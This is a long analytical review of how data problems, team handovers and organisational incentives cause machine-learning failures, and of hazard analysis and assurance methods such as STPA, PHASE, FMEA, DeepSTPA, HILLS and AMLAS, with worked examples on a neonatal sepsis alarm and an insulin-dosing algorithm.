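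The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which a data problem leads to growing trouble later in the process. They report that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The 92% is a share of people, not of projects or models. The definition is also broad, covering anything from wasted effort to harm to a community. The researchers did not measure whether two readers would classify the same transcript the same way.

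They sorted the cascades by four causes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some people described several.

| Cause | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little knowledge of the field of use | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
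| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

The most common cause of cascades was that developers trained models on clean data and physical conditions later changed, for example when wind moved a traffic camera or dust settled on a lens. Cascades of this kind took the longest to appear, in some cases two to three years. The cause looks purely technical, but an organisation can be partly responsible. One practitioner in Indian healthcare described errors that entered the data when nobody serviced the eye-scanning equipment every 12 months.

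Incentives for the people who collect data can lead directly to technical faults. Developers often gave this work to nurses, farmers or patrollers who already had a full-time job and received little or no extra pay. In one conservation project, people collecting data in the field often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded their position every hour instead of every five minutes and made the data useless for the model. A health worker in India stopped collecting data carefully after noticing that the salary was the same either way. Paying more did not always help, because high payments sometimes led people to collect too many examples of one kind.

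Conflicting incentives affected 8 of the 14 practitioners in Africa but only 2 of the 16 in the United States. One likely reason is that the Americans mostly used existing data, while most of the others had to collect their own with local partners. With groups this small, a few different interviewees could have changed these proportions considerably.

Good records prevented some cascades. A robotics team lost four months of data because collaborators changed the format without understanding the context and nobody had recorded the necessary details. By contrast, a team studying marine life kept such full notes that an entry about the time of a lunch break later helped it diagnose a fault and save a large part of its dataset.

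### A model that learned from missing records

One cascade began with a model that predicted where poachers in India would strike. Its training data left out most of the poaching attacks. The developers found this out only after they had deployed the model, when patrollers objected that the predicted locations were wrong and the two groups investigated together.

An ordinary test could easily have missed the gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that poachers strike at 100 places and the records contain 30 of them, mostly near roads. If the model identifies 27 of the recorded places, its measured success rate is

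27 / 30 = 90%

If it identifies only 7 of the 70 unrecorded places, its true success rate is

(27 + 7) / 100 = 34%

Testing the model on more of the same records would not reveal the difference.

The patrollers were too few to cover the whole area, so wrong predictions could have drawn them to some places and left others open to poachers. Patrols that followed the model could also have created a feedback loop, because they would have recorded more attacks where they looked.

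Sambasivan and colleagues think most cascades can be avoided if developers act early. This case supports their view. The patrollers could recognise the mistake without knowing how the model worked, but the developers did not draw on the patrollers' knowledge until after deployment.

### What the handovers lose

In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied how data scientists, who build models, work with software engineers, who build the products around them. They interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations for 30 to 60 minutes each and compared the answers with published research. They also sent a draft to the interviewees, and the ten who replied all broadly agreed with it.

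The first handover concerns requirements. Thirteen organisations built a model first and designed a product around it later. Another 13 added a model to an existing product or plan, and two developed both in parallel. Whichever came first, model teams often received little guidance beyond an accuracy goal and rules on data security. They did not learn enough about how people would use the result. The preterm sepsis team limited the number of alarms, but a team with only an accuracy target would have had no reason to do so.

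Information also fails to travel in the other direction. One project manager wanted to claim that a system would produce no false positives, and the data scientist had to explain that this was impossible. Such promises can leave users unprepared for the system's mistakes.

Training data caused the most common disagreements. One data scientist received a spreadsheet with only 50 rows. Others trained models that did well on the data they were given but poorly in the finished product, where the data were different. This dataset shift was present from the first day because nobody had told the model team what the live data would look like. In another organisation, several teams added features to a shared database until each row had thousands, and changed the data without warning the people whose models depended on it.

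At the third handover, engineers integrate the model into the product, and even common words can cause confusion. A data scientist may use "performance" to mean accuracy, while an engineer takes it to mean response time. In one organisation, the two teams had different assumptions about the model's inputs and discovered this only late in the process. Staffing can make such problems worse. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, published in 2023, quotes a practitioner whose organisation had one software developer for every four machine learning scientists, which left the developers little time to help.

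Several model teams told Nahar and colleagues that their responsibility ended once they had tested a model's accuracy and delivered it. But several product teams tested the complete system only informally, and some organisations passed the job to a quality department that had never tested machine learning. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry (data on how the product behaves in use). Each team might assume that another was checking, so an update that improved a model but harmed the product could go unnoticed.

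The sample leans towards the machine learning side of these disputes. Of the 45 interviewees, 23 worked mainly on machine learning and only 9 on software engineering. The researchers spoke to few managers and no clients, and at several organisations they interviewed only one person. A product team, for example, might have explained that it supplied 50 rows of data because the model team never said how many rows it needed.

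### Practitioners' views of safety engineering

Two years before their analysis of the sepsis alarm, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked whether safety engineering could help technology companies with such problems. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), they interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies, mostly for an hour each. The interviewees assessed social and ethical risks, which include discrimination as well as physical injury.

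The interviewer used examples from outside machine learning to introduce two methods: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part or step can fail, and Leveson's STPA. Each explanation took about five minutes, followed by ten minutes of discussion.

The practitioners thought both methods could add structure to work they often did by brainstorming. They liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose, and that it includes people and other automated systems. Some worried that FMEA would direct attention to components and miss the way people use them.

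Incentives were a major obstacle to assessing risk. Companies judged product teams by what they launched and research teams by what they published, so both saw risk assessments as a delay. Some companies had formal ethics reviews that teams could skip. People who found a risk often lacked the authority to make anyone fix it.

The practitioners also lacked time. One described having a month to create a dataset for testing how a product could go wrong, which left little time to question the assumptions behind it. A full hazard analysis would have taken time from that work and required skills that few of the companies' engineers had.

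The third obstacle was that nobody could say exactly where a system began and ended. One research scientist found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system. Another did not know who should check that a test dataset was representative, the research team that made it or the product managers who used it. The boundaries of a general-purpose model are even harder to define, because it has no single setting in which to look for hazards.

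Unclear boundaries make STPA harder, but they are also a reason to use it. If two teams cannot agree on who checks a dataset, diagramming the process together will at least expose the disagreement before it causes a fault. However, somebody needs the authority to require both teams to take part.

These interviews show only first impressions. None of the interviewees had expertise in safety engineering, and only two were engineers. People whose job is to assess risks may welcome a structured method more readily than the developers who would have to supply the information.

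Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) wrote in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers rarely used such methods outside traditional safety-critical fields, and again named time, expertise and system boundaries as problems. Their position paper relies on earlier studies for this claim, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Labels that pass through several companies

A more recent interview study shows the handover problem in the car industry, where one company may label images, another may train software on them and a third may build the car. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, held between October 2024 and April 2025. The researchers identified 18 types of annotation error, after dropping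 problems that came up three times or fewer.

One interviewee explained that a carmaker's requirements may not go directly to its suppliers, so the instructions can be incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators who label the images. Annotators in one project were unsure whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. Another project used a list of object categories from the United States that did not include trams. A model trained on those labels could not learn trams as a separate category, however carefully the annotators worked.

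Annotators often did not know what the data were for, and some said they could do better work if they knew. The purpose can determine which mistakes matter. An expert at a carmaker warned against drawing the box around an object too small, because underestimating its size causes problems for collision avoidance. An annotator who doesn't know the data are for collision avoidance has no reason to treat a box that is too small as worse than one that is too large.

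Some experts complained that annotation guidelines were vague, but longer guidelines are not necessarily better. One expert at an annotation company said annotators should not have to read 140 pages. Software that suggests labels can save time, but annotators sometimes approved its suggestions without checking them properly. Researchers found the same automation bias among doctors. In annotation, it can put errors into the training data before the model exists.

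Nahar and colleagues had already heard of labelling companies that disagreed widely when working from the same unclear specification. The newer interviews suggest that this problem persists, at least in the European car industry. They cannot show whether it has become more or less common, because the two studies covered different kinds of company.

### Building on another company's model

Many teams no longer train the main model in their product. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Most of them used language models through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Their products included a system for writing clinical reports, a tool for analysing legal documents and voice controls for cars.

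The main finding was that teams could often tell that a product gave bad answers but could not work out what to repair. The fault could lie in the prompt (the instructions given to the model), in the step that retrieves documents for the model, or in the model itself. Nushi and colleagues had faced the same problem with their captioning program, but they could inspect and correct the output of every model in it. A product team can still try part of their method by supplying the right documents by hand and seeing whether the answer improves. If neither this nor rewriting the prompt helps, the team may have to wait for the supplier to fix the model or choose another one.

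Testing relied mostly on human judgement. Twelve practitioners began with informal trials that they called "vibe checks", and none ran the large public benchmarks on their finished products. Users' ratings were of limited help, because a lawyer who clicks a thumbs-down button does not say which of several possible errors occurred.

van der Maden and colleagues defend informal checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models. That is reasonable for finding new kinds of failure, but an impression that nobody records is a poor way to compare versions. One designer avoided this weakness by giving similar prompts to a set of fictional characters and scoring the answers in a spreadsheet. The scores were still subjective, but the designer could compare them.

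These teams test the product but cannot tell where a fault lies, whereas the earlier model teams that Nahar and colleagues described tested the model, and often nobody systematically tested the product. The difference is partly due to who was interviewed, since van der Maden and colleagues deliberately recruited people who build products on existing models.

Large companies also have trouble evaluating products that use language models. In a later study led by Nahar at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, only 36.3% reported having proper mechanisms for this, according to van der Maden and colleagues.

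One of the 19 practitioners had found STPA useful in practice. He used it to turn unwanted outcomes into requirements and attached a test to each requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken. Rismani's interviewees had hoped for this kind of structure, although one person's account cannot show how well it works elsewhere.

Companies that buy a model also have to work out who is responsible for its faults. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a report of an industry meeting on software security, some participants paid for popular models and relied on the suppliers to handle vulnerabilities and licences. Another participant warned that buyers still have to deal with prompt injection, in which text from outside contains instructions that manipulate the model. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting six months later still found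 it hard to decide which outside models to trust, and often relied on company agreements and internal checks. Even if an agreement settles who pays for a failure, a hospital still needs to know which patients the model is likely to fail on.

The handovers therefore still happen, and some are now between companies. This probably makes data cascades harder to trace, because a product team that uses a model through an API usually cannot examine the model's training data or question the people who collected it. There is even less evidence about agents. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) points out that earlier interview studies of AI-based software predate the shift to agents.

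### From interviews to recorded harm

People usually describe a failed handover from their own side. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed AI practitioners, not the nurses and patrollers who collected the data, and heard the health worker's remark about pay from a start-up founder. In the car industry, an annotation expert criticised clients' long guidelines, while an expert at a carmaker said teams labelling data internally might pass on details in meetings and then forget them. Both may be right, but interviews alone cannot show which problem caused more wrong labels.

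Like accident investigations, interviews lack comparison cases, because a developer is more likely to remember the handover that lost four months of data than the many that went smoothly.

The evidence that faults lead to injuries is weaker still. Sambasivan and colleagues list harm to communities among the consequences of cascades, but many of their examples end with a discarded dataset or repeated work. One practitioner recalled a medication tracker, built by an acquaintance, that stopped receiving data from an older user who turned out to have died. The account is second-hand and does not establish that the software contributed to the death or that a better model could have prevented it.

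The experts who reviewed Saeeda and colleagues' list of annotation errors wanted the researchers to study real failures and record how often each type of error occurs and how much it affects safety. A carmaker could start with the pedestrians its software misses in test drives, check how annotators labelled similar people in the training data, and compare those labels with the instructions the annotators received. If the instructions had changed as they passed through the suppliers, the carmaker would have a record linking an organisational fault to a missed pedestrian.

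## Hazard analyses and assessment frameworks

Accident investigators reconstruct a hazard after it has hurt someone. A hazard analysis is an attempt to find it on paper first. Engineers have several methods for this, and the one that fits machine learning processes most naturally is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the method that Leveson built on STAMP. Analysts who use STPA work backwards from the outcomes they want to avoid:

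1. They list the losses, draw a boundary around what the people in charge can change, and name the hazards inside it.
2. They draw a control diagram of who or what directs each part of the process, and what information comes back.
3. They go through every control action and look for circumstances in which it would create a hazard.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, and write safety requirements to prevent it.

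Rismani and colleagues applied these steps to the preterm sepsis alarm. They published the losses, the hazards, the control diagram and a summary of the unsafe control actions, but did not write out the actions in full or derive safety requirements. The example below follows their published analysis and labels anything added as illustration.

### Losses and hazards for the sepsis alarm

The published analysis lists five losses: the infant's life or health, staff time, the reputation of the doctor and the hospital, the privacy of medical data, and the quality of the care and the technology. It has separate boundaries for collecting the data, developing the model and using it on the ward. The analysts named three hazards in using the model on the ward.

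| Hazard | Losses it could lead to |
|---|---|
| The doctor misunderstands the model's output | Life or health, time, reputation, quality |
| The doctor wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics | Life or health, reputation, quality |
| The doctor diagnoses sepsis too late | Life or health, reputation, quality |

The links in the right-hand column are judgements, and some are debatable. Treating a healthy infant for sepsis surely takes staff time, yet the analysts did not link that hazard to lost time. For data collection, they linked a training set that is too small to lost time and quality but not to loss of life, although a model trained on too few infected infants could easily miss some cases.

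All three hazards also describe something a doctor does, but strictly, a hazard is a state of the system. The last one, "the doctor diagnoses sepsis too late", might be better worded as, for example, "an infected infant on the ward is not receiving treatment". This wording covers a nurse who silences the alarm and a pharmacy that delivers the antibiotics late, neither of which an analyst would look for under the original.

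### The control diagram

Each controller in the diagram, whether a person or a program, has a control algorithm, which is how it decides what to do, and a process model, which is its set of beliefs about the thing it controls. The sepsis alarm's control algorithm is a formula and a threshold. A doctor's control algorithm is medical judgement, and the doctor's process model is what he or she currently believes about the infant.

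The table shows the diagram for a hospital that requires doctors to use the alarm. The first three control actions come from the published analysis. The last row and the whole feedback column are illustrative.

| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback the controller needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Warn of high risk | Doctor | Heart rate and oxygen readings |
| Doctor | Order a blood culture | Laboratory | Culture result |
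| Doctor | Diagnose and prescribe | Infant | The infant's condition and later tests |
| Whoever sets the threshold | Choose the score that triggers an alarm | Alarm | Number of alarms, and infections the alarm missed |

Drawing the last row shows that the person who sets the threshold will hear about excessive alarms, because tired staff complain, but not about missed infections. A missed infection appears in the records as an infection that a doctor found, and nobody has a reason to report it to them. The feedback they receive therefore leads them to raise the threshold but never to lower it.

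Rismani and colleagues' guideline for such analyses requires every controller to have a goal, actions that can reach it, up-to-date information about the process, and a broader understanding of how the process works. The doctor has the goal and the actions, but the information is weaker, since an alarm that doesn't sound could mean a low score or no score at all. The doctor may also lack the broader understanding if nobody has told them how many infections the model fails to flag.

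### One unsafe control action in full

A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to provide it, provides it when it does harm, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. The published analysis of clinical use lists 12 unsafe control actions, four for each of three control actions. For the alarm, the four are a missing alarm, a false alarm, a late alarm and too many alarms.

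An unsafe control action has five parts. Written out for a missing alarm, as an illustration, they are:

- Source: the alarm.
- Type: the action does not occur.
- Control action: warn the doctor of high risk.
- Context: an infant is developing sepsis, and the score is just below a threshold that the hospital raised to reduce alarms.
- Hazard: an infected infant is not receiving treatment.

The context is the most useful part of the entry because it shows that the software did what the hospital had asked for. If the entry recorded only that the alarm failed to sound, an engineer would look for a fault in the software.

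In a hospital where doctors may ignore the alarm, the alarm is not a controller, so a missing warning is not listed as an unsafe control action. It appears only in the last step of the analysis, as missing feedback that leads the doctor to order a culture too late. An analyst who stopped after listing the unsafe control actions would miss it.

### Scenarios and safety requirements

For the last step, the published analysis describes scenarios in general terms. For example, a late or missing alarm leaves the doctor misinformed about the infant's condition, or frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore or disable the system. The more specific scenarios below and all the requirements are illustrations.

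| Scenario | What is inadequate | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff complain, and somebody raises the threshold without checking the effect | Feedback to the person who sets it | Replay recent patients' records at the new threshold, and have a named doctor approve the share of infections missed |
| The doctor takes silence to mean that the infant is well | The doctor's beliefs about the alarm | Show on the screen how many infections produce no early alarm; order cultures on clinical signs whatever the score |
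| A sensor slips, the software computes no score, and the ward hears nothing | Feedback about the alarm itself | Display the time of the latest score, and mark it as missing after two hours |
| A nurse hears the alarm and waits for the next hourly score | Coordination on the ward | Set a time limit for examining the infant |

None of these requirements involves changing the model's weights, and some are easier to check than others. An engineer can unplug a sensor to test whether the system shows that a score is missing, but confirming that doctors no longer take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well is much harder.

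Each requirement changes the process, so the analysts have to review the diagram again. For example, if the hospital sounded an alert for every missing score and each of 20 infants lost the signal twice a day, the ward would hear 40 more alerts a day. Fixing the missing-score problem would then cause alarm fatigue. A mark on the screen would be quieter, but a busy nurse may overlook it.

### PHASE and its three cases

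Rismani and colleagues used their experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which keeps STPA's four steps but changes how analysts interpret them. Analysts count social harms as losses alongside death and injury. They draw boundaries around stages of development and use, because developers can choose their data and design but have little direct control over what a model learns. A component can be a controller in one diagram and a controlled process in another. PHASE also adds a class of scenario in which a model changes after release, through retraining or wider use, and the existing safeguards no longer fit.

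They developed these changes on three systems with very different models. The sepsis alarm, which uses a linear formula, needed the least adjustment, mainly to account for the alarm's double role on the ward. Most of the unsafe actions were outside the formula, including nine in data collection. One of the hazards in data collection was a training set containing information that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis, like the antibiotic orders in Epic's original model.

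The second case was the Canadian project to set insulin doses by reinforcement learning. The analysts had to treat the learning algorithm as a controller whose internal model of the process changes while it runs. The algorithm directs the pump and receives readings from a glucose monitor. The patient receives insulin and supplies data, but cannot communicate directly with the algorithm or the pump. The analysts named only two hazards, too much insulin and too little, and found 17 unsafe control actions that could lead to them.

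One of their scenarios is a monitor that takes readings more or less often than the algorithm expects. Suppose, with invented figures, that the algorithm assumes readings are five minutes apart when they are really ten minutes apart. If blood glucose falls by 20 units between readings, the algorithm calculates

20 / 5 = 4 units a minute

when the true rate is

20 / 10 = 2 units a minute

It would then cut the insulin too sharply, although the monitor measured correctly and the algorithm did its sums correctly.

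The analysts found no social risks when they drew the boundary around the device, but they found some when they moved it. In the design stage, a simulator that leaves out some groups of patients could produce doses that do not suit them. In the patient's home, a caregiver could misread the device's alerts, and a doctor could prescribe the device to someone who should not have it. The choice of boundary probably affected the results more than the choice of guide questions did.

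The third case was a group of text-to-image programs that film-makers use to sketch scenes. The analysts drew the boundary around the making of one storyboard (a sequence of sketches for a film) for one client, because "use of the program" would have been too vague to show whether anyone inside the boundary could control a hazard. Within it, the artist controls the wording of the request and the choice of image. The analysts also found hazards earlier in the process, in how company teams worked together. For instance, the people responsible for ethical review might have too many requests to answer in time, and the product team would then prepare its data with old filters.

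The three cases support the claim that analysts can apply STPA to very different kinds of model, but they are weaker evidence that the resulting lists are right. One person led all the analyses, and co-authors and outside experts checked them. The sepsis alarm and the insulin algorithm were still research projects, so there were no accidents or near misses to compare the lists with. Rismani and colleagues tried the guideline on graduate students and used their comments to improve it, but did not test whether the students found more with it than without it.

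They also acknowledge that control and feedback diagrams fit some relationships badly. When a nurse and a doctor talk a case through and reach a decision together, neither is controlling the other in any useful sense. An analyst has to either force them into a hierarchy or leave the conversation out.

### Failure modes or control actions

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the older method that developers discussed in interviews, starts from the ways each part or step can fail. Analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it is likely to occur, and for how hard it is to detect, and multiply the scores:

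risk priority = severity × occurrence × detection

The product gives a team an order in which to work, which STPA does not, but that order can mislead. With invented scores, a rare and nearly fatal failure might have a priority of 9 × 2 × 5 = 90 and a common nuisance the same priority, 3 × 6 × 5 = 90, although few hospitals would rank them equally.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which preceded the work on PHASE, applied both methods to image generators at three stages. The table shows how many problems were identified with each method.

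| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the models in a product | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence and mean little. The lists were incomplete by design. At the first stage, for example, the team applied STPA to four of the six control actions in its diagram. An analyst can also lengthen any list by splitting one problem into two.

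Using both methods, the team found a filter that is supposed to remove words from other languages but also removes new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. The program might then fail to interpret the words that artists from those groups use. Only with STPA did the team find problems in how people work together. In one, the group responsible for ethical review tells the product team too late what to filter. In another, the product team never sees the results from the filter that checks finished images, so it adjusts the image model without knowing what the filter blocks.

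This advantage depends partly on how the team set up the FMEA. At the first stage, the team listed six filtering operations and asked how each could fail. If they had added "agree on the filtering requirements" as a seventh step, lateness might have come up there too. But they would have had to think of adding that step, whereas STPA requires analysts to say who controls each filter, so the people who set the requirements are on the diagram from the start.

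A more basic limitation of the comparison is that the same person led both analyses, using the same interviews and workshops. She could hardly forget what she had noticed with one method when she applied the other. A fairer test would give the methods to separate teams who knew the system equally well.

### Methods that look inside development and the model

Most applications of STPA to learning systems have started after development ended. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers, mostly on cars, ships and robots. According to its table, only two modelled both development and operation. Leaving out development is a serious omission for a learned model, because a fault that appears on the road may have started with a label or a training choice months earlier.

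Their remedy, DeepSTPA, extends the control diagram in two directions. It goes back in time to include the preparation of data or simulated environments, training and evaluation, with the developers as controllers, and it goes down to include the layers inside the model. They demonstrated it on an automatic emergency brake that learns by trial and reward. One unsafe control action is a developer providing an incomplete reward function. For example, if the reward penalised collisions but not needless hard braking, the trained brake might stop the car for every plastic bag, causing following drivers to run into it. An analyst who began with the finished brake would see the wrong braking command but not the decision that caused it.

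The extension into the model's layers is less convincing. One of its entries is a setting that makes a layer extract too little information from its input. The resulting requirements include adding variety to the training data and balancing the exploration of new actions against the use of known ones. Developers do these things anyway, and the requirements as written set no limit that a test could show the model to have missed. PHASE, by contrast, found that a boundary drawn tightly around the model was of little use to developers, because they could neither see nor steer much of what it had learned. This position seems better for a safety assessor with limited time, who can ask how often the brake fails to respond to a pedestrian at dusk and leave it to the developers to find the layer responsible.

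Qi and colleagues rate the hazards identified as "comprehensive" for DeepSTPA and "partial" for STPA. The ratings are their own, and the STPA analysis they compared against came from another paper about a minimal braking system with sensors, a controller and a brake. They reason that a larger diagram has more control actions and so more ways to go wrong, which is true of any larger diagram, whatever method produced it.

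*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from a related group, starts instead from HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Analysis). In this method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a plant and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each part. Combining "no" with "flow", for example, leads the team to ask what happens if nothing comes through the pipe. The paper adapts the method, under the name HILLS, to an underwater vehicle that finds a dock with a camera and a learned object detector.

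One hazard analysis of a vehicle divided it into the system as a whole, the development of its models, and the inside of the models. The analysis kept many of the old guide words but gave some a new meaning, so that "less" refers to too little data instead of too little water. It also added five guide words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" and "perturbed". "Incapable" refers to data that people cannot label, and "perturbed" refers to data that an attacker has altered.

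In one chain of events, the camera sends no data, the vehicle takes no action, and the current pushes it off course into an unsafe area. A second guidance system based on sound would help equally in this case and when the camera works but the detector misreads the image. To find out why the detector misreads images, the analysts look one level down, where one cause is people labelling pictures wrongly. They then look inside the model, where another cause is an unsuitable setting in a layer.

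HILLS sensibly lets a team stop once it has dealt with every hazard at the upper levels, since fixes to the whole system are usually easier than fixes inside a model. The weak point is the connection between levels. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same guide word at two levels, which might connect "no action" by the vehicle with "no localisation" by the model. But they concede that experts choose guide words subjectively, and two teams may describe one problem in different words. They also sketch a network of probabilities to link causes, threats and fixes, using figures they made up for illustration. The analysis includes a user and the people who label data, but not managers, suppliers or regulators.

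### Hours and dollars

Developers told interviewers that they lacked the time for hazard analysis, but few studies report how much it takes. In the comparison of FMEA and STPA, the lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, so one method at all three stages would take 30 to 36 hours, or about a working week. This excludes the time spent learning how the system worked, which involved hour-long interviews with eight specialists and workshops with 15 artists. Someone inside the company would already know some of that, but a real analysis would have to be more complete. The papers on DeepSTPA and HILLS give no hours, though the DeepSTPA paper rates the time and cost of its method as "high" and those of ordinary STPA as "low".

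Hong and colleagues tried to reduce the work by giving parts of it to GPT-4o, an older language model. For an assistant that recommends hiking trails, they used the model to help list 20 possible stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then used the model, under human supervision, to merge the hazards into 50. By contrast, PHASE's guidance is to list four to six losses and never more than ten.

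Listing the hazards took relatively little effort, but the team still had to choose which ones to act on, and its choice shows how a long list can distract people from serious hazards. One of the 50 hazards was that the assistant might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions, which could kill a hiker. The team picked three others to work on: poor personalisation, the lack of a central monitoring screen, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent to the use of their data. These were good enough to demonstrate the method, but a company that chose the same way would make its system look safer on paper without making hikers any safer.

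The later steps were more encouraging. After adding a monitoring screen to the design, the team reviewed its control actions and noticed that nothing ensured anyone would look at the screen, or keep looking after too many notifications. Uber seldom watched the video from the cameras in its test cars, so the fault the team found on paper is a realistic one. Hong and colleagues conclude that people could anticipate many harms that companies later call unforeseeable. Their example supports this for the harms on the list, but they did not compare the list with one drawn up by safety engineers, so the example gives no evidence about the harms GPT-4o missed.

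### Longer lists and fewer accidents

The main weakness of this research is that no study shows that a hospital or carmaker that used one of these methods had fewer accidents. The studies show only that a method leads analysts to more hazards, or to hazards of a different kind, which is easier to measure. The comparison of FMEA with STPA acknowledges that such results are hard to validate because they concern events that have not happened.

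A longer list of hazards does not necessarily make a system safer. The extra hazards may be trivial or impossible, or they may make the important ones harder to find. Managers may also read the right entry and do nothing, as often happened before famous disasters. At Uber, a hazard analysis might have listed jaywalkers and operators' phone use alongside the disabled Volvo brakes, which could have made the danger harder to overlook, but Uber would still have had to decide to hire a second operator.

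A direct test would be to compare accident rates at companies that use a method and companies that don't. Serious accidents are too rare for this to be easy. Suppose a method halved the rate, and researchers followed two equally large groups of companies. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the number of accidents they would need in the group without the method is roughly

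(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)² ≈ 47

Another 24 or so in the other group brings the total to about 70 serious accidents. Companies that choose to analyse hazards are probably more careful in other ways too, so even a clear difference between the groups would not settle whether hazard analysis prevents accidents.

Researchers could run smaller tests now. They could give several teams the design documents of a system that later had an accident, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and see which teams identify the combination of factors that caused it. Uber's one-second braking delay would be a good case if the participants had never heard of it. Researchers could also plant known hazards in the description of an invented system, much as others planted errors in teams of agents, and count how many hazards and how many harmless items each team lists. A hospital could compare an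 analysis made before installing a system with the near misses its staff report in the following year. Unlike the existing counts, all three tests would measure whether analysts find the hazards that matter.

Until then, the case for these methods is mostly structural. A diagram can show that nobody tells the person who sets the threshold about missed infections, which a test of the model cannot reveal. That is a good reason to draw one, especially since it takes days instead of months, but not to treat the finished diagram as proof of safety.

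### From hazards to a safety case

A list of hazards doesn't specify how well the model must perform. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York addressed this in 2021 with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It guides developers through six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence for the model's safety case.

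AMLAS begins after engineers have analysed the hazards of the whole system and decided what the model must contribute. An illustration with the sepsis alarm shows how much rests on that decision. Suppose a hospital wants at least 40% of infected infants to get early treatment because of the alarm, and nurses respond promptly to 80% of true alarms. The model must then flag

0.40 / 0.80 = 50%

of infected infants early. The developers would translate this into requirements for the data, such as enough infants of very low birth weight, and for the tests, such as a minimum result for each group of infants. If the model reaches only 47%, as in the Dutch team's replay of old records, it fails.

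The hospital has another option, however. With a model that flags 47%, it would meet its goal if nurses responded promptly to

0.40 / 0.47 ≈ 85%

of true alarms. Improving the response from 80% to 85% might be far easier than improving the model. A developer who receives "flag 50%" as a fixed requirement cannot see this choice, though he or she can take the problem back to the people who set it. AMLAS makes the reasoning from a system hazard to a test result explicit, and that is its strength. But if the first analysis left out the nurses, the safety case can be complete at every later stage and still rest on a false assumption.

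In March 2026, the safety consultancy Adelard wrote a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation that starts with the whole "AI-modulated system" and then moves to the AI component. For the sepsis alarm, an assessor would first ask what happens on the ward if the alarm stays silent all night, and then how accurate it is. The model can be held to a lower standard if regular examinations would catch most infections anyway, but it must meet a much higher one if doctors have cut back on examinations because they trust the alarm. This approach is compatible with AMLAS, which an assessor could use on reaching the component. In practice, the two frameworks differ in what an assessor examines first, and so in what is likely to be neglected when time runs out.

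The US National Academies' 2025 report on machine learning in safety-critical applications sets out research priorities, whereas AMLAS gives developers a procedure to follow now. A regulator who must approve a device this year will find the procedure more useful, but the need for further research is a reason not to assume that completing it settles whether the device is safe.

Preston, Sujan and Habli's criticism that assurance neglects people and organisations applies to any of these frameworks if users apply it narrowly. In the calculation above, the 80% for nurses matters as much as the 50% for the model because the hospital multiplies them. But a developer would normally test the model on hundreds of infected infants, while the figure for nurses might be a guess. A safety case that addressed this criticism would need evidence of similar quality for both figures, and would need to specify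 who updates the nurses' figure when, for example, the hospital cuts the night shift.

The table below compares the methods' coverage of the three levels of complexity. It describes how each method was used in the work discussed here, though most could cover more with more effort.

| Method or framework | Technical complexity | Process complexity | Organisational complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA on image generators | Failures of filters and models | Steps in data preparation and use | Little |
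| STPA on image generators | Filter and model settings | Handovers, timing and feedback | Teams within a company |
| PHASE | Components, but little inside the model | Development and use, including changes after release | Teams, workloads and mandatory use; little on regulators |
| DeepSTPA | Down to the model's layers | Development and operation | Little beyond developers' decisions |
| HILLS | Down to the model's layers | Data collection, labelling and operation | None |
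| STPA with a language model (Hong and colleagues) | Little inside the model | Monitoring, user feedback and updates | Outside groups with an interest, but little on suppliers |
| AMLAS | Main focus, from data to deployment | Mostly taken from an earlier system analysis | Little |
| Adelard's report | After the whole system | Starting point | Depends on where the assessor draws the system's boundary |
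| Preston and colleagues' critique | Not enough without the other levels | People who work with the technology | Organisations around the technology |
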